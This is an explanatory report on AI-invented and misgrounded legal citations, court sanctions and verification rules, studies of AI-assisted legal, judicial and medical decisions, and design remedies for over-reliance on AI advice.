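Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026, up from the 2,184 that Vaquill reports for 10 October. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

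Vaquill downloaded the database's October data and found that most of the US entries (885 of 1,492) involved people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which lawyers submitted filings with AI errors. About 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. This does not prove that small firms are more careless, because the figures do not show how many briefs firms of each size filed with AI help. Large firms might also make similar errors but have staff who check citations before filing.

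The database counts only detected cases. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings used AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. Such estimates are uncertain, however, because the same article reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

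The errors in the database are also unrepresentative because it includes only those that someone noticed. Of the 50 most recent decisions listed in early May 2026, 42 involved invented material, and one involved only the misrepresentation of a real case. Suppose lawyers file 100 invented cases and 500 real cases that do not support the point, and courts notice 80% of the first group and 4% of the second. Their decisions would mention 80 invented cases and 20 misrepresented ones, even though misrepresentation was five times as common.

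Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". The detected cases are few compared with the roughly 15 million civil cases Americans file in state courts every year, but there may be many errors that courts miss.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models. This is plausible, although *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation errors did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both models are now old, so the test is weak evidence about the tools lawyers used in the second half of 2026. More lawyers may also be looking up citations before they file.

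Part of the fall could reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* gives an October 2026 total of 2,203, apparently from the same database, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older decisions after 2025 ended. The figures for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

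### Real citations that do not support the answer

Legal publishers have tried to stop AI from inventing cases by having it search a database of real ones before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, tested whether this works. The researchers compiled 202 legal questions and put them to three commercial tools and GPT-4. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they could not select only those the tools answered badly.

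Magesh and colleagues first checked whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. An answer is misgrounded if it misinterprets a source it cites for an important claim or cites one that does not apply. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as support. The researchers count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

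| Tool, as tested in spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without searching. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it often failed to give a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and about 45% for each of the other two. The rates for those two were not significantly lower than GPT-4's.

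The 17% to 33% range is the share of answers that contained at least one false statement, though people often quote it as if it described citations. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for errors. Many of the questions were deliberately difficult. Some contained a false premise, and others concerned law that had changed. The tools still made many errors on ordinary questions, such as those from practice bar exams.

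Some of the errors would be hard to notice. Westlaw's tool said that the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* held the opposite of what it did. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law on public camping as valid and cited the judgment that had struck it down. In another answer, it relied on an overturned abortion precedent but cited a later case that described the precedent, and it displayed a symbol correctly showing that the later case was still good law. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed and had not been overturned would have found nothing wrong.

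Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of answers left the rule in and removed the citation that would have let a lawyer detect the problem.

The companies have since replaced these products, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. Newer tests measure different things. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveyed evaluations of legal AI and found that they appear slowly in a fast-changing field and measure different tasks. These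 evaluations therefore cannot show how quickly the tools are improving.

Court records suggest that lawyers still need to check the output of specialist products. Vaquill counted 117 entries for US lawyers that named a tool. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a tool sold to lawyers. These figures often depend on what lawyers told the court, and a lawyer may find it less embarrassing to blame an expensive legal product than a free chatbot. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

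### Trials of AI assistance

Controlled trials show AI can save lawyers time, but its effect on the quality of their work depends on the task. Worledge and colleagues summarise two earlier trials. In one, 59 law students completed drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, with little change in quality. In the other, 206 law students read legal complaints. Those who saw AI highlighting finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality, but those who saw AI summaries were neither faster nor better.

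In a 2025 trial, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks. Students did better work in less time when they used either a reasoning model from OpenAI or a specialist legal tool that searched for sources. Those who used the reasoning model produced more invented material than students without AI, while those who used the specialist tool produced about the same amount.

Worledge and colleagues tested AI on courts' own work. When a defendant does not respond to a debt claim, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the papers meet the law's requirements. Staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each case. The researchers examined 92 such requests and found six with defects serious enough to block a judgment. The court had not rejected any of the six.

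The researchers built an assistant that examines a case file and recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. It first extracts quotations and tables from the file, and the software checks that each one appears there. The model writes its explanation only after this check, with links to the lines it used. The 66 law students in the trial each reviewed 12 cases, and a random half of them had the assistant.

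| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across seven requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. On six of the seven, they were also one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone. This would be complementary performance, but these differences were not statistically significant.

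The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that the unaided students had judged correctly. The type of task probably made mistakes easier to catch, since a quotation from the file can settle whether a creditor stated a payment date, much as a path through a maze can be checked by eye. By contrast, the physicians in the dermatology study had to judge whether a relevant-looking passage answered a medical question. Public defence workers seem to see a similar difference. The 17 interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saw the most potential for AI in reviewing evidence and less in legal research.

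The average gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how well the assistant prevents the most harmful mistake, which is approving a judgment that the law forbids. Much of the gain came from students no longer rejecting valid claims. Students with the assistant caught nine of 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment, while unaided students caught eight. The benefit was clearer when creditors had requested too much money. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 such errors, while those without it caught 11.

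The trial also gave students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Staff who have four minutes might read fewer of the cited lines and accept more of the assistant's errors. But staff already miss serious defects, so the assistant could improve their decisions even if they relied on it too much.

### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Long before language models, some US courts began using statistical scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. The best-known legal challenge to these scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool, that rated him a high risk.

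Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court ruled against him because he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it said that a score must not determine the sentence, and that reports containing one must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies suggest the tool may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

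Loomis could correct a wrong input, such as a conviction that was not his, but he could not argue that an input had too much weight in the score, because he could not find out how much each one counted. The warnings may persuade a judge to give every score less weight, but they do not help the judge recognise which scores are wrong.

The court also accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. A judge cannot easily know this.

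Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) used the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin, to measure how a score affects a judge's decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, rates a defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends whether to require cash bail. The judge decided almost 1,900 cases and saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of them.

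The decisions were hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. So the researchers divided defendants into those who would offend whatever the judge decided, those who would offend only under a lenient decision, and those who would not offend either way. Nobody can tell which group a given defendant is in, but the researchers could estimate the judge's decisions for each group under certain assumptions.

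In these preliminary data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was weak evidence that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In a later analysis of the same trial, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not measurably improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Following its recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The trial involved only one judge, who may not have been typical.

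Elsewhere, judges have often departed from scores. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score and made release the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found that the law caused only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

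Judges who depart from a risk score are not always making a mistake. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were often lenient towards young defendants even though the sentencing tool rated them high risk. The judges may have agreed that young people reoffend more often but valued the outcomes differently because they considered young defendants less blameworthy.

Other departures do seem to be mistakes. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. This conflicts with the result from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. The studies involved different tools, courts and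 measures of accuracy, so a court cannot assume that either result applies to its own judges.

These findings give little support to the fear that judges simply obey risk scores. However, judges can compare a numerical score with their own impression. A language model that drafts the reasons for a decision could influence judges differently, and none of these studies tested that.

### Rulings that cited invented authorities

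A false citation can do more damage in a ruling than in a brief. A court order takes effect unless someone challenges it, and later courts may rely on it. The error sometimes starts with a lawyer, because many US judges ask the winning side to draft the order. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order drafted by a lawyer without noticing that it relied on two non-existent cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in 2025.

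Charlotin's database lists several similar cases from spring 2026. In one, the Georgia Supreme Court vacated an order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The database attributes invented citations in that case to both the prosecutor and a judge. In Quebec, the Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented decisions and one invented scholarly work. India's Supreme Court began examining claims that a company law tribunal in Mumbai had cited several nonexistent judgments. The claims were unproven when Charlotin recorded them.

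Court staff can also introduce such errors. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) credits the judge with detecting the errors, but a defence lawyer had written to the court about them. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT, so the judge had accepted AI output without knowing it.

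Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that the legal profession should be very reluctant to use generative AI. In her view, fluent text encourages professionals to defer to it, and invented sources hide what a conclusion is based on. Readers can follow an ordinary judgment's citations and test its reasons, which they cannot do if the cited sources do not exist. The argument is strong for text that a model generates without sources, but weaker for tools such as the Los Angeles assistant, whose users can compare each recommendation with the file.

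### Professional duties and sanctions

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of generative AI. These include competence, confidentiality, supervision of staff and honesty towards the court. Under the opinion, lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court, and must correct false citations, misstatements of law, misleading arguments and failures to mention controlling authority. This duty covers most of the errors in Hicks's list, including those that a citation lookup cannot find.

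According to the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill, how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This fits the earlier rule that a check should depend on the error rate and the possible loss. But a lawyer rarely knows a tool's error rate, and one who wrongly believes that a legal AI product cannot invent cases may conclude in good faith that little checking is necessary. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit said that lawyers must verify both citations and propositions whatever tool they use, according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

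Sanctions give lawyers a stronger reason to check AI output, because they then bear part of the loss, but the sanctions are usually modest. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a meaningful sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

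Courts often punish lawyers more for what they do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *LeTennier*, a New York case, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was unimpressed by the argument that 90% of the citations were accurate, and imposed a $5,000 penalty for this misconduct. This approach encourages lawyers to correct errors quickly, which limits the harm, but it gives them less reason to check their work before filing.

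Penalties are also inconsistent. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that declined to sanction a lawyer for false quotations, although a dissenting judge wanted a penalty. According to Charlotin, another court refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a non-existent case because the lawyer had innocently relied on Bloomberg Law. If courts excuse lawyers for trusting a specialist tool, lawyers have less reason to check its output.

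It is unclear how much sanctions deter lawyers. Cases involving them kept rising for years after *Mata*, but so did the use of AI, and without sanctions there might have been more cases. Sanctions mainly deter errors that courts are likely to detect. They give lawyers more reason to look up cited cases than to read them carefully, because a lawyer who skips the careful reading will often get away with it.

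### Verification rules

Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). California's State Bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, according to *Commit or Abstain?*.

If lawyers complied with the first half of the Florida rule, invented cases would almost disappear from their filings. But lawyers already had a duty not to cite invented law, and some still sign briefs they have not checked. Some would likewise sign the statement without doing the lookup. The rule could still help by reminding a rushed lawyer to check at the right moment. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against one.

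The effect of the second half depends on what "accurately cited" means. If only the name, court and quotation have to be right, the lawyer who used Lexis+ AI's answer about the Missouri camping law could comply without noticing that the court had struck the law down. If the case must also support the point, the lawyer has to read it. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* states the stricter standard that an authority must exist and must say what the lawyer claims it says. Checking citations under either standard would not reveal a missing precedent or an argument that the AI dropped.

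People without lawyers account for most of the US cases, but ABA opinions do not apply to them. They also may not know how to read a judgment or whether it is still good law. A free lookup could help them avoid citing invented cases, but courts still depend on opponents and their own staff to catch other errors.

### Guidance for judges

In October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It commits the judiciary to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt, and covers matters such as pilots, training and governance.

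Testing could reduce errors by keeping unreliable tools out of the courts. The promise not to replace judges does less to stop them from accepting errors. A judge who signs an AI draft after a quick glance has still formally made the decision, as the Georgia trial judge did with the lawyer's draft. A pilot would need to measure how often judges notice planted or naturally occurring errors, as researchers have done with clinicians.

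Separate guidance from the judiciary, last updated in October 2025, makes individual judges personally responsible for whatever they issue and advises them against using AI for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify independently. Judges may use AI to summarise text, although a summary can omit a fact that decides the case. EU law instead classes some uses of AI by courts as high-risk.

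Quebec's 2026 guidelines are stricter and bar judges from using AI for legal reasoning. If judges comply, they will not get false precedents or persuasive but wrong arguments directly from a model, but they could still get them through a lawyer's brief. An intern's undisclosed use of ChatGPT would also be as hard to detect in Quebec as it was in New Jersey. The ban rules out possible benefits too, such as a model finding a precedent that both sides had missed. The guidelines do not cover arbitrators, one of whom issued the Quebec award that relied on invented decisions.

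## Ways to reduce over-reliance

Courts mostly try to reduce over-reliance by telling lawyers and judges to check AI output, and by punishing some who do not. Software designers, hospitals and law firms can change whether and when people see AI advice, what appears beside it, and how people learn to use it.

### Less reliance on wrong advice, or on all advice

A remedy can lower q, the rate at which people accept wrong outputs, by helping them tell right advice from wrong or by making them follow all advice less often. The second approach may do more harm than good when the AI is usually right.

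In the dermatology study, the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. If a general warning had made the physicians 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer in both groups, they would have kept about 5 more right answers but missed about 17 more corrections, so they would have made about 12 more mistakes overall. Over-reliance would have fallen, but if each mistake were a missed cancer, about 12 more patients would have gone undiagnosed. The warning would be worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevented were more than about 3.6 times as harmful as the ones it caused.

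Measuring only total accuracy can also miss a change in reliance. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), over-reliance rose when the AI's advice came with predicted outcomes, but accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups.

### Answering first and other forced pauses

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt quick, intuitive judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. A forced pause might make people think about the case in front of them.

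The study's 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

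| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but total accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that participants chose the right ingredient on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right with the ordinary designs, and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore helped people separate right advice from wrong, but it also seems to have led them to miss some right answers. The 5-point drop is a rough inference from rounded figures, and the true drop could be smaller.

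Even a small loss matters if the AI is more accurate. If people responded the same way to an AI that was wrong on only 5% of meals, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%. With these figures, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time.

Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore end up with a version that encourages over-reliance.

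The benefit may also depend on the user. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, so they differed only on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

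Later evidence on answering first is mixed. In the re-arrest experiment described earlier, it brought people closer to the right level of reliance but slightly increased discrimination loss, the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored no better overall than those who saw GPT-4's assessment first, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

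Answering first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, though this difference could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. GPT-4 received the physicians' first answers and often repeated them, so the trial did not isolate the effect of forcing physicians to answer first. GPT-4 was also accurate on these cases, so there were few AI errors that answering first could have helped physicians catch.

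Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, acknowledge that answering first can cause under-reliance. They propose that users also estimate how likely the condition is before they see the advice. The software would then combine that estimate with the system's record, using Bayes' rule:

P(disease | flag) = (s × P) / (s × P + f × (1 − P))

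Here P is the user's estimate, s is the share of diseased patients whom the system flags, and f is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. In the earlier invented series of 1,000 lesions, the system labelled 800 low-risk. The other 200, which we can treat as flagged, included 84 of the 100 cancers. A flagged lesion therefore has an 84 in 200, or 42%, chance of being cancer, though a physician who knows that the system flags 84% of cancers might think the chance is 84%. If the physician had put a lesion's chance at 1% before seeing the flag, the flag raises it to only about 6%.

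Mikhaylova and colleagues proposed this display without testing it. The calculation also assumes that the physician's estimate and the AI's output are independent evidence. If the same dark patch raised both, the formula would count it twice and overstate the risk.

### Evidence for and against several options

Most decision support gives the user one answer to accept or reject. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative he called evaluative AI. The software presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one, so the user has to weigh the evidence. For a suspicious lesion, it might list the features that favour melanoma and those that favour a harmless mole.

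The drawback is that the physician no longer sees the AI's conclusion, which may be better than their own. In the dermatology study, hiding the AI's answers would have removed many useful corrections unless the evidence alone led physicians to the same answers. LLMs can also write a persuasive case for a false option.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) describes a "devil's advocate" AI that argues against whatever the user has chosen, even if it would have recommended the same thing. This could make people reconsider their mistakes, but it could also talk them out of right answers, so it helps only if they can tell a sound objection from a weak one.

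In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the ChatGPT-5 reasons that helped students covered every answer to a question. This indirectly supports showing evidence on several options. But the students also saw which answer ChatGPT-5 recommended, so the result does not support hiding the recommendation.

Giving people extra analysis does not always reduce over-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested LLM-written analyses in two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another.

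### Sources instead of written reasons

Users could also judge the AI's sources directly instead of reading its account of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI gave a verdict and a certainty score for each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two source documents with one click, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

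| Written reasons shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The small differences in how often people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance. All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so the written reasons had no clear effect on people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The reasons led people to read fewer sources, which could save time but could be dangerous if the reasons misdescribe the sources.

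The experiment cannot show whether the sources themselves reduced over-reliance, because every group had them. But it suggests that people will read sources that are easy to reach. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed external links only 10% to 28% of the time. For lawyers, this suggests putting the relevant passage of a judgment beside the sentence that cites it, as the Los Angeles court assistant did with lines from the case file.

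Sources can also mislead, as some citations did in the dermatology study. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the sources as reasonably reliable. Some participants then used statistics in the text as a sign of credibility. A lawyer would know which court had issued a judgment, but might need much longer than five minutes to read it.

### Stating how reliable the system is

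Vendors often state a system's overall accuracy. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this figure with more specific ones. They asked 272 people in the United States to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants made 10 practice predictions and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right in 80% of the cases.

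One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answers. A third group was also told that the AI was 80% accurate overall. A fourth saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and a fifth saw how often the AI had been right about similar people. That last figure came from a second model, trained to sort people into groups according to where the first model tended to make mistakes.

The table gives each group's average score and its odds of following the advice, compared with people who saw only the AI's answers. Odds are the chance of following the advice divided by the chance of not following it. "Low" and "high" mean that the case-specific figures for a wrong answer were below or above 80%.

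| Information shown | Score | Odds: AI right | Odds: AI wrong, figure low | Odds: AI wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Seeing the AI's overall accuracy seems to have made people more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. People shown this figure did not score significantly higher than people without AI. The case-specific figures helped people tell right advice from wrong, and both groups who saw them scored significantly higher than people without AI.

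But people followed these figures even when they were misleading. The researchers had chosen the AI's errors so that half came with a low figure and half with a high one. People rejected more of the errors with low figures and accepted more of those with high figures, so their overall acceptance of wrong advice did not change significantly. The gain came mainly from following right advice more often. A display like this therefore depends on accurate figures, and the second model was only 66% accurate at predicting when the first would be wrong.

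Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply these results to medicine. They recommend telling physicians how a system has performed on similar past cases, and say this was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support that claim well. People who saw a misleadingly high figure for similar cases accepted the wrong answer more often than people who saw no figure. They accepted it somewhat less often than people who saw a high confidence score, but that difference was not significant. Confidence scores also produced a slightly higher average score, so the experiment does not show that similar-case figures are better.

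Showing a system's accuracy on similar past cases could still be useful in medicine. The Swedish ECG software could have displayed "right on 66% of past flutter diagnoses", which would have been much more informative to physicians than its overall accuracy of 91%. To produce such figures, a hospital needs enough similar cases with known outcomes. If a system was right on 16 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Physicians may most need these estimates for rare conditions, but those estimates are the least certain because there are few past cases.

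*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing physicians reliability figures for AI advice. In the trial, 72 physicians received six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Three LLMs from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

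This is promising, and adding three more models costs little. But the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the lights helped physicians tell one from the other. The trial also tested the two aids together, so it cannot show the effect of either alone. Other LLMs may find planted errors unusually easy to detect because ChatGPT did not make them itself. If several models share a real mistake, the light could be green even though the advice is wrong.

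### Withholding advice when the system is unsure

A system could withhold its least certain advice and leave the physician to decide those cases alone. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, including 30 of the 100 it is least confident about. Hiding its advice on those 100 would keep physicians from seeing 30 wrong answers, but also 70 right ones. If physicians would get 66 of the 100 right with the advice and 60 without it, hiding the advice would reduce over-reliance but cause six more mistakes.

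Physicians might also trust the remaining advice more and accept a larger share of its errors. They could make omission errors by mistaking the absence of advice for an all-clear.

Selective display works best when people are good at the cases that the AI finds hard. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) provides some evidence of this. Its participants classified possible skin cancers, and on their own they were right only 53% of the time, far less often than the AI. Yet on two of the three cases that the AI got wrong, more than half of the participants were right. Selective display could have helped with those two cases, but only if the AI's confidence had been low on them.

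Cohen and colleagues calculated how a related policy would have performed on their visual puzzles. The policy used the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students, who had seen the AI's probabilities. It would have accepted more of the AI's correct advice than the students did (95.0% compared with 75.8%) but corrected fewer of the AI's errors (31.2% compared with 37.5%), so the benefit came from relying on the AI more. Unlike selective display, this policy has the software make the decision when it is confident, as in learning to defer.

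A milder option is to show a warning only when the AI is unsure. Buçinca and colleagues tested this as one of their ordinary designs and found that it did not differ significantly from an explanation without a warning.

### Training users

Training could help people tell right advice from wrong if it taught them where a particular system fails. Physicians who knew about the Swedish software's weakness on flutter could check those diagnoses more carefully and still accept most of its fibrillation diagnoses. A general lesson that AI makes mistakes doesn't show them which outputs to doubt, so it may only make them more cautious about everything.

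General training has not been enough to prevent over-reliance, as the earlier trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training showed. Making the advice optional did not prevent it either, since about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Neither that trial nor *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, had an untrained group for comparison, so they cannot isolate the effect of training. Medical schools are developing their own courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

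Practice with feedback may work better than lectures. Participants in the income experiment made better decisions with case-specific figures, but did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues infer that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure to it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because every group received the same practice and feedback. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which intervening while doctors made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about their biases did.

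A 20-hour course for 500 physicians takes 10,000 hours of their time. Some of what they learn may also become outdated when the vendor updates the model, because the new version may fail on different cases.

### Time pressure and the shortage of trials

A remedy that works in an experiment may be impractical in a clinic. If a doctor has 40 recommendations to sign in a morning, a 30-second wait before each one adds 20 minutes. In the Chinese trial by Tao and colleagues, consultations without the chatbot lasted an average of 4.4 minutes, so an extra 92 seconds would have lengthened them by about a third and taken some of that time from other patients.

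People may also learn to click through a pause or a warning without thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to LLMs, notes that some research has found cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance. A hospital could limit these problems by forcing pauses only for outputs that are often wrong or could cause severe harm if wrong, such as a "low risk" label on an unusual lesion.

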